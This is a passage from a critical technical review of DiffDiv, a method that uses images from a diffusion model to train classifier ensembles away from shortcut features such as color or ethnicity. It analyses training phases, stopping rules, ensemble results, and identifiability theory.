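so a sample that starts from the noise $(1.0, -0.4)$ ends at $(1, 1)$, because the sum is positive. Now take a denoiser that estimates each number from that number alone, $\hat{x}_j = \tanh(\alpha_t z_j / \sigma_t^2)$. The same noise ends at $(1, -1)$, a combination that the training data lack. Over many samples this second denoiser makes mixed combinations half the time, which is the best ratio for DivDis.

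The second denoiser models each feature accurately but separately, so it misses how the two go together. Training penalizes this mainly at certain noise levels. With equal parts image and noise, the average squared error per number is about 0.45 for the separate denoiser and 0.23 for the joint one. At $t = 0.2$ both errors are below 0.01, because each number can then be recovered without using the other. A network could therefore plausibly learn the features before the link between them, though it would still learn the link if training went on long enough.

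### Three phases of training

Scimeca and colleagues trained a generator from scratch on each of three datasets. ColorDSprites contains simple drawn shapes that vary in color, orientation, scale and shape. UTKFace and CelebA contain faces, and the features were ethnicity, gender and age in UTKFace, and pale skin and an oval face in CelebA. Each feature had three levels in ColorDSprites and two in the face datasets, and in training every feature matched the label perfectly. The training data therefore contained only 3 of the 81 possible feature combinations in ColorDSprites, 2 of 8 in UTKFace and 2 of 4 in CelebA. All three generators were U-Nets, networks that shrink an image in stages and then enlarge it again, with about 9 million parameters.

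Novel combinations did appear, such as hearts in colors that no training heart had, and girls from a generator whose training data linked childhood to the other gender. To count them, Scimeca and colleagues trained a nearly perfect classifier on the full ColorDSprites dataset, with all 81 combinations. They then applied it to samples from generators trained for different lengths of time. They describe three phases:

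- In the "burn-in" phase, the classifier counts many images as novel, but the images do not yet look like the data.
- In the "originative" phase, fewer images are novel, but they resemble the data and some show plausible new combinations.
- In the "exact" phase, the generator reproduces the training data almost perfectly and the new combinations become rare.

The high count in the first phase means very little, because the classifier labels every image, even a smear of color. If it labeled the four features at random, 78 of every 81 smears would count as novel combinations. The count therefore falls in the second phase partly because the classifier misreads fewer bad images, and the count alone isn't enough to tell where useful novelty begins. Also checking whether each image resembles a real shape would help.

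Scimeca and colleagues did this count only on ColorDSprites, where they could train the classifier on images of every combination. For the faces, they inferred the useful phase from how much the generated images diversified an ensemble. No other group appears to have published a replication of the three phases, so the evidence for them comes from one dataset of drawn shapes.

The phases also changed the explanation for why the method works. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the work, attributed it to an inherent ability of diffusion models to represent correlated features independently. The later version, which an ICLR workshop accepted in 2025, found that more training removes the new combinations, so the ability to generate them seems more like a temporary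 stage in learning than a lasting property of the model.

### How long to train

The useful training length varies a lot between datasets and between parts of the paper. The table gives it in epochs, or full passes through the training set. The last row multiplies epochs by dataset size.

| | ColorDSprites | UTKFace | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 34,998 | 1,634 | 2,914 |
| Epochs for the example pictures | 25 | 800 | 1,000 |
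| Epochs for the main ensemble tests | 100 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Epochs that gave good diversity, roughly | 20 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Originative phase, in epochs | 10–100 | 450–800 | 1,000–1,200 |
| Originative phase, in images processed | 0.35–3.5 million | 0.74–1.3 million | 2.9–3.5 million |

The phase starts a hundred times later on CelebA than on ColorDSprites when measured in epochs, but only about eight times later when measured in images processed, so much of the difference comes from the size of the datasets. Designers still could not use an image count from one dataset as a rule for another, because the ranges for the two face datasets do not overlap.

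The CelebA range ends at 1,200 epochs, which is also when training stopped. The generator had not been seen to enter the exact phase by then, so the true range may be longer. On ColorDSprites, the main tests used the end of the range, five times the training length linked to good diversity in the supplement. This may not have mattered much, because Scimeca and colleagues report similar results across broad stretches of training.

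### Can the ensemble show when to stop?

Designers who lack mixed-feature images can't train the classifier used to count them. Scimeca and colleagues propose using the ensemble to choose which stage of the generator's training to sample from. Designers save the generator at many points in training, train an ensemble on samples from each saved version, and pick the version that gives a large rise in diversity with little loss of accuracy on ordinary validation images. On ColorDSprites, this method roughly identified the originative phase for all five disagreement losses they tried. Their ensembles had 100 members each, so the search takes a lot of computation, though designers could presumably use fewer members.

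The stopping rule can fail if the designers measure diversity on generated images. Members that have learned a flip rule look highly diverse on those images and lose no accuracy on real ones, so the stopping rule would favor the generator with the most recognizable flaws. Measuring diversity on real images with uncorrelated features would avoid this, but DiffDiv is supposed to work without such images. Scimeca and colleagues did use some of them to tune the strength of disagreement, so even the ColorDSprites test did not limit the designers to correlated data.

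There are two more reasons for caution. First, diversity and accuracy tended to move in opposite directions across the experiments, and the rule doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up for a given rise in diversity. Second, the researchers rescaled each measure so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. On that scale, even a generator that never makes a mixed-feature image has a best stopping point. It would be safer to compare the unscaled rise in diversity with the rise an ensemble gets from images that certainly contain no new combinations, such as training images passed through the generator.

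### Local parts before global links

Kamb and Ganguli's theory gives the clearest reason to expect mixed images from fully correlated data. Many diffusion models use convolutional networks, which compute each part of the output from a limited neighborhood of pixels and apply the same rule everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli derive the best possible denoiser under these two limits. It compares small patches of the noisy image, rather than the whole image, with patches of the training images, so distant patches can match different training images. The output is a mosaic in which every pixel matches the center of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble.

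Their simplest example is also a case of perfect correlation. The training set has two images, one all black and one all white, so the color of any region determines the color of every other. An unrestricted model can produce only those two images. A denoiser limited to patches of 3 by 3 pixels can produce a vast number of new images that mix black and white areas, as long as each pixel has the majority color of the patch around it.

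The theory also predicts the individual images that trained networks generate. For networks with only convolutions, the median $r^2$ between predicted and actual images was 0.94 to 0.96 on four standard datasets, where 1 is a perfect match, using the better of two network designs for each dataset. For a network with attention layers, which directly connect distant parts of an image, the median was 0.77 on one dataset, compared with 0.48 for a theory in which the model only copies training images.

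In the running example, this suggests that a diffusion model should separate an animal from its background fairly easily, because they occupy different patches. The outline is harder, since no training patch contains the edge of a cow against sand. Color and shape share the same patches, so it is less clear that a local denoiser would separate them, though it could still generate a green heart if the heart's patches were closer to the training data than any alternative. Kamb and Ganguli did not train on correlated features like these, so these predictions extrapolate from their results.

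The theory has trouble explaining the exact phase, because a network that can only use small neighborhoods should keep making mosaics however long it trains. A U-Net, however, can use information from the whole picture. Kamb and Ganguli found that their U-Net had learned to use absolute location on faces, where eyes and mouths occupy regular positions, but mostly had not on the other datasets. Locality may therefore be a tendency, like the separate denoiser in the two-number example, that training gradually corrects when the data make that useful.

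Two related works support that reading. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) studies artificial data built from nested parts and finds that networks learn this structure from correlations across increasingly wide contexts as the training set grows. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis, predicts that models with limited data will produce images whose neighboring parts fit together but whose overall composition is wrong. A cow on sand is one such image. Both results concern the amount of data rather than the length of training, but they suggest an explanation of the three phases in which the generator first lacks even the parts, then has the parts without the long-range links between them, and finally has both.

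If this is right, better generators would be less useful for producing feature combinations missing from the training data. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that a final attention layer makes distant regions of an image more consistent with each other. Such a layer might also shorten the phase in which an animal appears with the wrong background.

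### Simple statistics before complex ones

Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, describe a different order of learning. They trained a U-Net on small grayscale photographs and regularly tested it on artificial data that matched the photographs' average and pairwise pixel correlations but had no other structure. For roughly the first thousand steps, the network removed noise equally well from the photographs and the artificial data, so it was using nothing beyond pairwise correlations. It did better on the photographs only later in training.

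In a simplified model, learning one kind of higher-order structure can provably require far more examples than learning pairwise structure. The number needed for pairwise structure grows in proportion to the number of values in each input, while the number needed for the higher-order structure grows at least with the cube of that number. Making the inputs ten times larger would multiply the first requirement by ten and the second by at least a thousand.

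The link between a color and a shape is probably higher-order, because no single pair of pixels reveals that a shape is a heart, so the network might learn it late. But Bardone and colleagues also prove that higher-order structure becomes as easy to learn as pairwise structure when the two share a correlated underlying cause. Fully correlated features share such a cause, the class, so color could help the network learn shape, and the useful phase might be shorter than the first result suggests. This remains uncertain because the theorem covers single directions in the data, not the separate features of an image.

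### Avoiding copies is a different problem

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found two time scales that at first seem to explain the originative phase. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small grayscale images of faces. Good new faces appeared after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of images. Copies of training images appeared only later, after roughly 300 steps per training image, so the gap between the two times grows with more data. They counted a generated face as a copy if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training image as from the second nearest.

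During that period, though, the model approximates the population rather than the training set. This theory explains how the model can generate new cows, but it gives no reason to expect cows on sand if the population has none.

The figure of 300 steps per image does help to interpret the exact phase. For a training set the size of ColorDSprites, it comes to about 10.5 million steps, over a hundred times as long as good images take to appear. The originative phase on ColorDSprites ended much sooner, at only ten times the training length at which it began. The comparison is rough because the networks, images and training methods differ, but it suggests that the novel combinations vanished because the generator had learned the correlation, not because it had begun to copy. Repeating the experiment with training sets of different sizes would test this. Using ten times as many images should make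 the useful phase end about ten times later if copying ends it, but should matter much less if learning the correlation does.

### What generators can do on request

Most experiments on new combinations use a generator that receives labels for the features it should draw, and their results are less encouraging for fully correlated data. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained such a generator on images of a large red circle and of the three combinations that differ from it in one feature. It first learned to draw these four. At around 20 epochs it could draw combinations that differ from the nearest training combination in one feature, and at around 40 it could draw a small blue triangle, which differs in two.

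This order is the reverse of DiffDiv's, where new combinations appear early in training and then disappear. The difference comes from the training data. If some training images differ only in color, a model fits them better by learning to control color separately, which also lets it generate new combinations. In DiffDiv's data, color and shape always change together, so new combinations become rarer as the fit improves.

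Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness of each gain with a simple model. If a task needs $n$ separate abilities and the generator has a chance $p$ of acquiring each one at any step, the chance that it has them all after $t$ steps is

$$\left(1 - (1 - p)^t\right)^n.$$

When the labels are fully correlated, the generator has no way to learn which one refers to color and which to shape, so $p$ for separate control would be close to zero and waiting would not help. Consistent with this, in one of their tests a generator trained on data that tied small size to triangles drew small triangles when they asked for small circles. Further training on the missing combinations did not cleanly fix the problem, because the new examples overwrote what the generator had learned before.

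In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much variety in the training data is enough by training generators on about 15,000 images of colored shapes and varying the number of colors in which each shape appeared.

| Average number of colors per shape in training | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 40% |
| 4 | 59% to 100% |
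| 6 or more | 100% |

Extra images of the same combinations gave no consistent gain. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found the same pattern in more complicated scenes. Accuracy fell as the researchers withheld more combinations, and increasing the number of images from 10,000 to 100,000 helped little. The paper attributes earlier successes with single objects to data that covered the combinations densely.

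Fully correlated data give each shape a single color, which is below the range the table covers. They also fail a condition of a theorem that *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) discusses. The theorem guarantees correct new combinations only if the other features still vary when one is held fixed, but here fixing the color also fixes the shape. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so new combinations may still be possible without the guarantee.

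None of this directly contradicts DiffDiv. A generator that draws the wrong thing on request fails a test of control, but DiffDiv only needs a reasonable share of samples to contain new combinations by accident, in any order, and can discard the generator afterwards. The drawn-shape setup of Sethi and colleagues would make the missing comparison easy to run. They could give each shape one color, remove the labels and count the new combinations throughout training, using their pixel-based checks to reject smeared images that a classifier would mistake for new combinations.

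## How far do diffusion-generated images move an ensemble away from the shortcut?

In its second stage, DiffDiv trains an ensemble of 100 ResNet-18 image classifiers to fit the correlated training images and disagree on 3,000 images from the diffusion model. Scimeca and colleagues stopped training the diffusion model while it still generated new combinations of features. Each classifier has its own optimizer, so that the ensemble members learn along different paths. For comparison, the researchers also train ensembles to disagree on held-out real images with uncorrelated features, and a baseline ensemble with no disagreement loss.

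They try five losses, one at a time.

| Loss | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| DivDis | Statistically independent predictions with a balanced mix of answers |
| Cross-entropy | Giving a low probability to another member's top answer |
| KL | A large Kullback–Leibler divergence between two members' probabilities |
| L1 | A large absolute distance from the ensemble's average prediction |
| L2 | A large squared distance from the ensemble's average prediction |

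With $f_i$ for the predictions of member $i$ and $\lambda$ for the weight on disagreement, the KL loss is

$$-\lambda \sum_{i \neq j} D_{\text{KL}}(f_i \,\|\, f_j).$$

This has no lower limit, because one member can always reduce it further by moving its probability closer to zero for an answer to which another member gives some probability, whether or not the first member has learned a new feature.

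### A card-sorting test for classifiers

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, psychologists ask people to sort cards by a rule such as color or shape, and observe how easily they switch to another rule. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) adapts the test to find out which feature a classifier uses. In the training set, every feature predicts the label perfectly. The test images then combine features from different classes. For example, a small blue triangle might have the scale of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the color of class 3. If the classifier labels it "3", it is using color.

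For $K$ features with $L$ levels each, the score for feature $k$ is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{L^K} \sum_{v} P\big(\text{the classifier answers } v_k \text{ on } x_v\big),$$

where the sum runs over every combination $v$ of feature levels, $v_k$ is the level of feature $k$ in that combination, and $x_v$ is an image that shows it. This is the classifier's accuracy over all combinations when feature $k$ determines the right answer. A classifier that uses only color scores 100% on color and $1/L$ on everything else, because each color appears equally often with every level of the other features. With three levels, that is 33.3%.

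Three different kinds of network, each trained ten times from different random weights, preferred the same features. On the drawn shapes they relied overwhelmingly on color. On faces they preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age, though less strongly. When the researchers removed color from the predictive features, the networks preferred scale, and when they removed ethnicity, the networks preferred gender. Scimeca and colleagues attribute these preferences to simplicity. They argue that far more settings of a network's weights produce a rule with a short description than one with a long description, so training is more likely to find the short one.

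DiffDiv assigns each ensemble member to the feature on which it scores highest. This makes the results easy to read but hides two things.

Counting each member under a single attribute hides partial reliance. A member that relies mostly on ethnicity and somewhat on gender is counted as an ethnicity user, just like one that ignores gender. On faces, a member that takes a majority vote of ethnicity, gender and age scores 75% on each, so small errors decide which attribute it is counted under.

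A member can also count as having left the shortcut because it fails. One that guesses at random still scores highest on some attribute, which may not be the shortcut. A member that has learned ethnicity but reverses every answer also counts, because it scores zero on ethnicity and at least 50% on gender and age, although it uses neither.

### Most members keep the shortcut

Without a disagreement loss, all 100 ensemble members relied on color in ColorDSprites (the drawn shapes), ethnicity in UTKFace and pale skin in CelebA. The table shows how many of the 100 moved away from the shortcut under each loss on ColorDSprites and UTKFace.

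| Loss | Left color, generated images | Left color, real images | Left ethnicity, generated images | Left ethnicity, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 6 | 14 | 2 | 6 |
| Cross-entropy | 4 | 1 | 6 | 29 |
| KL | 11 | 9 | 6 | 24 |
| L1 | 11 | 9 | 23 | 38 |
| L2 | 7 | 16 | 17 | 37 |

On CelebA, at most 9 members left pale skin with generated images and 14 with real ones, and one of the five losses moved no member at all. (The paper's text gives the highest figure for color with real images as 14%, but its table gives 16%.)

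Scimeca and colleagues write in their abstract that the method is "sufficient to remove dependence on shortcut cues". This is true of some ensemble members at most. In the best case on each dataset, 89% of members still followed color, 77% ethnicity and 91% pale skin. Averaging the members' predictions would not help much, since the majority would usually outweigh the rest. The claim is easier to defend if it means only that the ensemble contains some members that rely on other cues, which a later stage could select.

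But the members that avoid the shortcut mostly rely on the next easiest feature instead. Across the five ColorDSprites ensembles trained with generated images, 39 of 500 members relied on a feature other than color: 32 on scale, 4 on shape and 3 on orientation. On UTKFace, 54 members relied on a feature other than ethnicity, 53 of them on gender and one on age. The 2021 tests found the same order of preference. If shape or age is the intended feature, disagreement mainly replaces one shortcut with another.

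Real images did little better at getting members to use shape, with 4 out of 500 doing so. A shortage of mixed-feature inputs can't be the reason, because if every combination absent from training is equally common in the real set, color and scale conflict in 69% of the drawn shapes, and ethnicity and gender conflict in two thirds of the faces. Training all 100 members at once may be part of the problem. Pagliardini and colleagues found simultaneous training unstable with D-BAT, even though they used far fewer models.

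### The cost in accuracy

Disagreement also made the members worse at the original task. The figures below are average accuracies on held-out images with the same correlations as the training set.

| Disagreement set | ColorDSprites | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% |
| Generated images | 76.2% to 91.6% | 75.7% to 83.7% |
| Real images | 72.9% to 86.5% | 79.8% to 86.5% |

Scimeca and colleagues describe the performance loss as negligible compared with methods that need real images. That description is fair for ColorDSprites and roughly fair for UTKFace, but performance on both datasets is at least 8 points lower than with ordinary training.

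The drop in these numbers means that many members no longer fit the training distribution well, which makes them weak alternative explanations of it. Every feature predicts the label on these images, so a member that switched to scale and used it correctly would still score 100%.

The averages also limit how many members could have failed completely. If the members' average accuracy is $\mu$ and their standard deviation is $\sigma$, the share of members at or below some level $c < \mu$ is no more than

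$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2}.$$

For the L1 loss on UTKFace with generated images, $\mu$ is 0.816 and $\sigma$ is 0.11. Guessing gives 0.5, so at most 10 of the 100 members did no better than guessing. At least 13 of the 23 that left ethnicity had therefore learned something that predicts the label. For the KL loss on ColorDSprites, $\mu$ is 0.786, $\sigma$ is 0.20 and guessing gives 0.333. Up to 16 members could have done no better than guessing, and these could include all 11 that left color. This worst case is probably too pessimistic, but ruling it out would require knowing the accuracy of each of those 11 members.

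Some members may also rely on features that nobody measured. In the DiffDiv supplement, several members that moved away from the main shortcut did not rely more on any other labeled feature. The 2021 tests had already suggested an unlabeled shortcut in UTKFace, because the three known features did not fully explain how well networks did on the correlated faces.

### What an ensemble of ten would contain

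Few designers will train 100 models, so it is useful to work out what a smaller ensemble might contain. Take the KL loss on ColorDSprites, where 10 members followed scale, 1 followed orientation and none followed shape. Suppose each new member independently has an 11% chance of leaving color. The chance that at least one of ten does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.11)^{10} \approx 0.69.$$

With two members, the usual number for DivDis, the probability is only 21%. Reaching 95% would take 26 members. These numbers are rough because the members affect one another through the loss, and the pressure to disagree may be different in a smaller ensemble.

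If shape is the intended feature, even the 69% is misleading, because a member that doesn't rely on color almost certainly relies on scale. None of the 100 members relied on shape, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Even at that rate, an ensemble of ten would include a member that relies on shape only about a quarter of the time.

### Why diversity can rise without new features

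The main evidence that generated images can replace real ones comes from a different measurement, in which Scimeca and colleagues compare how much the members' outputs vary, using each loss's own measure of diversity. Diversity with generated images was almost always within 5% of that with real images, and both were typically more than 50% above the baseline.

That result is compatible with most members keeping the shortcut, because several of these measures respond to confidence as well as to answers. Suppose two members both use color to choose among three classes. One gives its top answer 90%, the other gives the same answer 60%, and each splits the rest evenly. The divergence of the first from the second is

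$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 2 \times 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.2} \approx 0.23.$$

The measure would be zero if both members had output 90%. The ensemble is now more diverse by this measure, but both members still give the same answer and use the same feature.

Average pairwise diversity can also increase noticeably when only a few members move away from the shortcut. An ensemble of 100 has 4,950 pairs. If 89 members use color, 10 use scale and 1 uses orientation, then 989 of those pairs, or 20%, contain members that use different features. Mistakes also count as diversity, and the drop in accuracy shows that the members made more of them.

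On UTKFace, real images moved 134 of 500 members off ethnicity over the five losses, while generated images moved 54. Real images therefore changed the features of about two and a half times as many members, even though output diversity differed by no more than about 5%. On ColorDSprites the totals were closer, 49 with real images and 39 with generated ones, which is better evidence that the generated images had a similar effect there.

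### The tuning used real images

DiffDiv is meant for designers who have no images that break the correlation, but its experiments used such images to choose the weight on disagreement. For each weight it tried, between 0.001 and 10, DiffDiv trained 100 models to disagree on real images with uncorrelated features and measured their diversity on a second set of such images. It then picked the weight at which the accuracy and diversity curves crossed.

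This is a serious objection to the claim that the method needs no extra data. Anyone who has these images could put them directly into the disagreement set, and on UTKFace that worked better than using generated ones. Designers also couldn't just copy the published weights, because the best weight for the DivDis loss was 0.5 on ColorDSprites and 5.0 on faces, while the KL weight only went from 0.1 to 0.2. The crossing point of two curves with different units also depends on how the researchers scaled them, so it isn't an obvious optimum.

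The researchers chose weights that suited real images, so the tuning does not necessarily overstate how well generated images work. Generated images might have done better with weights of their own. Whether designers could find a good weight without any real mixed-feature images remains untested.

A diffusion model could perhaps generate the tuning images as well. *SAGE* (2026) generates extra training images for groups with few examples, and also synthesizes a balanced validation set. But those groups already appear in its training data, whereas DiffDiv's training data contain no minority groups. A validation set from DiffDiv's own generator would also fail to expose a flip rule.

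### More images and an earlier version

Scimeca and colleagues also tested whether more real images would help by enlarging the real disagreement set to the size of the training set. On ColorDSprites, the number of ensemble members that moved away from color rose by 1 to 7 for four losses and fell by 2 for L2. On UTKFace, the number that moved away from the shortcut rose from 6 to 24 with the DivDis loss. The researchers suggest that faces need more examples because their features are more complex.

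Scimeca and colleagues reported the same test in an earlier version of the work, presented at a diffusion workshop in 2023. Comparing the two versions makes that explanation less convincing. The table gives the number of ensemble members that moved away from the ethnicity cue, first with the smaller set of real images and then with the larger one.

| Loss | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
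| DivDis | 8, then 9 | 6, then 24 |
| Cross-entropy | 19, then 39 | 29, then 27 |
| KL | 41, then 45 | 24, then 32 |
| L1 | 37, then 43 | 38, then 34 |
| L2 | 38, then 36 | 37, then 42 |

In each version, a different loss improves greatly with more images. If complex features were the whole explanation, both losses should have improved in both versions. The tables don't report variation between repeated ensembles, so some of these changes may be due to chance or different weights. Neither version reports the same test with generated images. A shortage of generated images is unlikely to explain the weaker results on UTKFace, since 3,000 is nearly twice the number of training faces.

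The earlier version also reported larger shifts. With the KL loss and generated images, 25% of members moved away from color and 46% from ethnicity, compared with 11% and 6% in the later version. But average accuracy was only 61.8% on ColorDSprites and 58.8% on UTKFace, where guessing gives 50%. The members' accuracies on UTKFace had a standard deviation of 26 points, so at least one member must have scored 42% or less, clearly worse than guessing. A member can score that low by partly reversing the shortcut, and the card-sorting test may then count it as having moved away from ethnicity, so the 46% may include some broken models.

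In the later version, members fit the training data better and fewer of them moved away from the shortcut, yet the claims became stronger. Scimeca and colleagues wrote in their 2023 abstract that the method "can lead models to avert attention from shortcut cues", which describes both sets of results more accurately than the later wording about removing dependence.

### What other researchers have done since

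No other group appears to have replicated DiffDiv's ensemble results in print. In 2024, four of its five authors turned to a different substitute with SED, which trains ensemble members to disagree on hard training images. In the SED paper, Rubinstein and colleagues mention earlier attempts to generate disagreement data and say it is still unclear how to apply such methods at ImageNet scale.

Generated images have done more when designers know the shortcut and can have the generator change it. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) studies classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs, trained on data where the diagnosis is correlated with the direction of the X-ray beam. The researchers flip the direction in an image and count how often the classifier's diagnosis changes. With the strongest correlation, it changed 59.3% of the time after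 ordinary training and 11.5% after training that included generated images with the direction flipped. Neither duplicating the rare combinations of diagnosis and direction nor cropping, rotating or recoloring the images kept reliance on direction this low at every level of correlation.

That is a much larger effect than DiffDiv's, but the problem was easier. The designers specified the shortcut and the edited images kept their labels, so no ensemble was needed. Both the training data and the measurement also used generated flips, so some of the improvement may come from learning to ignore the generator's edits. Testing on real pairs of X-rays from the same patient would help show how much.

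*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) does the opposite by using a diffusion model to generate images in which the training correlation is even stronger, then training a deliberately biased classifier on them. Existing debiasing methods can use that classifier to identify what the main model should avoid, and the combination beat the best earlier results on every benchmark tested. The method works because diffusion models tend to reproduce the biases of their training data. DiffDiv needs images that don't reproduce those biases, and it remains unclear how many of the 3,000 generated faces avoided them.

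## How do the generator's biases limit which explanations can be told apart?

A generator can break the training correlation in thousands of images and still leave the intended feature tied to a shortcut, depending on which combinations of features it produces. Lee and colleagues treat rules as equivalent if they give the same answer on every unlabeled input. If two rules fit the training labels and give the same answers with equal confidence on the generated images, D-BAT, DivDis and ACE all assign them the same loss. The generator's mistakes therefore determine which rules count as different, whereas with real target data, rules count as different only if they differ on inputs like those the model will face.

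### One missing combination

The smallest example is the color-and-shape setting with a generator that makes images with color 0 and shape 1 but never the reverse. As before, the shape rule and the "at least one is 1" rule both reach D-BAT's lowest possible loss. In deployment, the "at least one" rule misclassifies every image with color 1 and shape 0. If the four combinations are equally common, its average accuracy is 75% and its worst-group accuracy is zero, the same as the color rule's.

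The learner's own bias then determines which of the two rules it learns. Suppose a linear classifier has the score $w_C C + w_S S + b$, where $C$ is the color and $S$ the shape, and must score at least 1 when the answer is 1 and at most $-1$ when the answer is 0. The classifier that meets these requirements with the smallest feature weights has the score $2S - 1$, the shape rule. On the same data, a classifier that starts from the color rule, $2C - 1$, and changes its weights and offset as little as possible to meet the requirements ends at $2C + 2S - 1$, the "at least one" rule.

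### Missing, rare and tied combinations

In ColorDSprites, the drawn shapes that Scimeca and colleagues used, the training data show only 3 of the 81 combinations of features. With three labels, the number of rules that depend only on these features and fit the training data is

$$3^{78} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{37}.$$

Each new combination in the disagreement set adds one answer on which rules can differ. If the generator makes 40 of the 78 new combinations, $3^{38}$ rules (about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$) share each possible pattern of answers on those 40 and cannot be told apart using the disagreement set.

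Most of these rules are absurd, and designers mainly want to separate four simple ones, based on color, orientation, scale and shape. Two images are enough to put these four in different equivalence classes. In one, the color and orientation could belong to class 1, the scale to class 2 and the shape to class 3. In the other, the color could belong to class 1 and the orientation to class 2. Ruling out the complicated rules would take images of nearly every combination of the four attributes, so disagreement training relies on networks not learning those rules.

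The remedy for a gap in the generator's output depends on its cause. If a combination is only rare, more sampling will find it. If one generated image in 1,000 shows a particular combination, DiffDiv's set of 3,000 images would contain about three examples, with a 5% chance of none. At one in 10,000, the chance of none is 74%. Three examples would have only 0.1% of the weight in the average disagreement loss, so designers might have to repeat those images or give them more weight.

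If a generator never produces some combination of features, drawing more samples from it won't show how two rules differ on that combination. Other images from the generator may still separate the two rules, so the harm depends on what else it produces.

The most misleading case is a generator that always changes two features together. If the class of the scale always matches the class of the shape, the generator can still make 27 combinations, 24 of them new, but the scale rule and the shape rule give the same answer on all 27. If only color varies separately and the other three features stay tied, the generator can make nine combinations. When these are equally common, two thirds of its images are new, but none separates orientation, scale and shape from one another.

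Scimeca and colleagues' count of new combinations can't detect such ties, because it includes every image outside the three training combinations, regardless of which features changed. For each pair of features, they could use their classifier to sort the generated images into nine cells and check the six where the features point to different classes. If all six cells were empty for scale and shape, the generator would be tying those features together.

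The ensemble results on UTKFace weakly suggest that the face generator may rarely have changed age without also changing gender. Of the 134 members that moved away from relying on ethnicity with real images, 11 relied on age, compared with one of the 54 that did so with generated images. However, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time even if the members were independent, which they are not.

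### When can images reveal the features behind them?

Whether a generator trained on unlabeled images can learn the separate features is a question of identifiability. A hidden feature is identifiable if enough data would determine it, up to harmless changes such as a different scale.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a negative result. Suppose that independent hidden features with a probability density generate the images. There are then infinitely many other sets of features, each a thorough mixture of the original ones, that would produce exactly the same distribution of images. For two independent features $z_1$ and $z_2$ with standard normal distributions, one such mixture is

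$$y_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

These are also independent and standard normal, so a method that sees only the images can't tell whether the "real" features are the $z$ pair or the $y$ pair.

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, found a case of this in images of a small square on a plain background. They split an image encoder's output into its main directions of variation without using labels. One direction clearly corresponded to the square's brightness and another to the background's, but two others mixed horizontal and vertical position. They point out that diagonal axes describe a position just as well as horizontal and vertical ones, so the separation has no unique solution.

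Fully correlated data do not meet the theorem's assumptions, because color and shape are not independent and a short list of combinations has no density. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent features but do not prove one. Their theorem also allows a method to succeed when its built-in biases happen to suit the data, so a diffusion model might still draw a green heart after seeing only red ones. DiffDiv also does not need a complete set of separate features, just some images that mix them.

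In the same paper, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Without labels for the features, they could not reliably identify which models had separated them. Designers might therefore obtain a generator that separates the intended feature from the shortcut and have no way to tell that it does.

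Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, study features that are correlated but still vary somewhat on their own. They consider generators that draw each internal variable independently. If one variable controlled foot length and another height, the generator would make tall people with tiny feet as often as tall people with large feet, which would not match the data. They prove that such a generator can match the data perfectly only if its variables mix the real features.

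They trained 4,260 models to measure how strong this effect is in practice. In one test, object size was strongly correlated with viewing angle. Even the model that scored best out of 180 on a standard measure of separation had two variables that each mixed size and angle. One followed the main line of the correlation, and the other varied at right angles to it. Some of these models could still handle combinations outside the training data, so mixed variables do not rule out mixed-feature images.

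This proof also doesn't cover fully correlated data, because it requires a smooth one-to-one match between the features and the generator's variables. If color determines shape, the two features carry the information of one, so no such match with two independent variables exists. The general argument still seems to support the same conclusion, because controlling color and shape separately doesn't help a generator on fully correlated data.

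Träuble and colleagues undid much of the mixing with a few labels, or with pairs of images that share some features and differ in others. Both remedies require designers with fully correlated data to obtain extra information. If color and shape always match in training, any pair that differs only in color must include an image that breaks the match, which is the mixed-feature image the designers lack.

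### What a deliberate alteration can isolate

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) gives a more positive result. It concerns an encoder, a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers. The encoder is trained to give similar outputs for an image and an altered copy. The paper calls the features that the alteration never changes "content" and those it may change "style". Under certain conditions, the encoder's output contains all the information about the content and none about the style beyond what the content implies.

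The theorem isolates the content as a block but does not separate the features inside it. If an alteration changes the ground but not the animal or a photographer's watermark, the animal and the watermark belong to the same block. Similarly, disagreement sets made from background swaps can't separate a rule that uses the animal from one that uses the watermark.

Unlike the theorem from Locatello and colleagues, this one allows the features to depend on each other. It requires three main things:

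- Distinct settings of the features must give distinct images, and small changes in one must correspond to small changes in the other.
- The original data must have a positive density almost everywhere, so that no substantial region of feature combinations is impossible.
- Every style feature must have some chance of changing.

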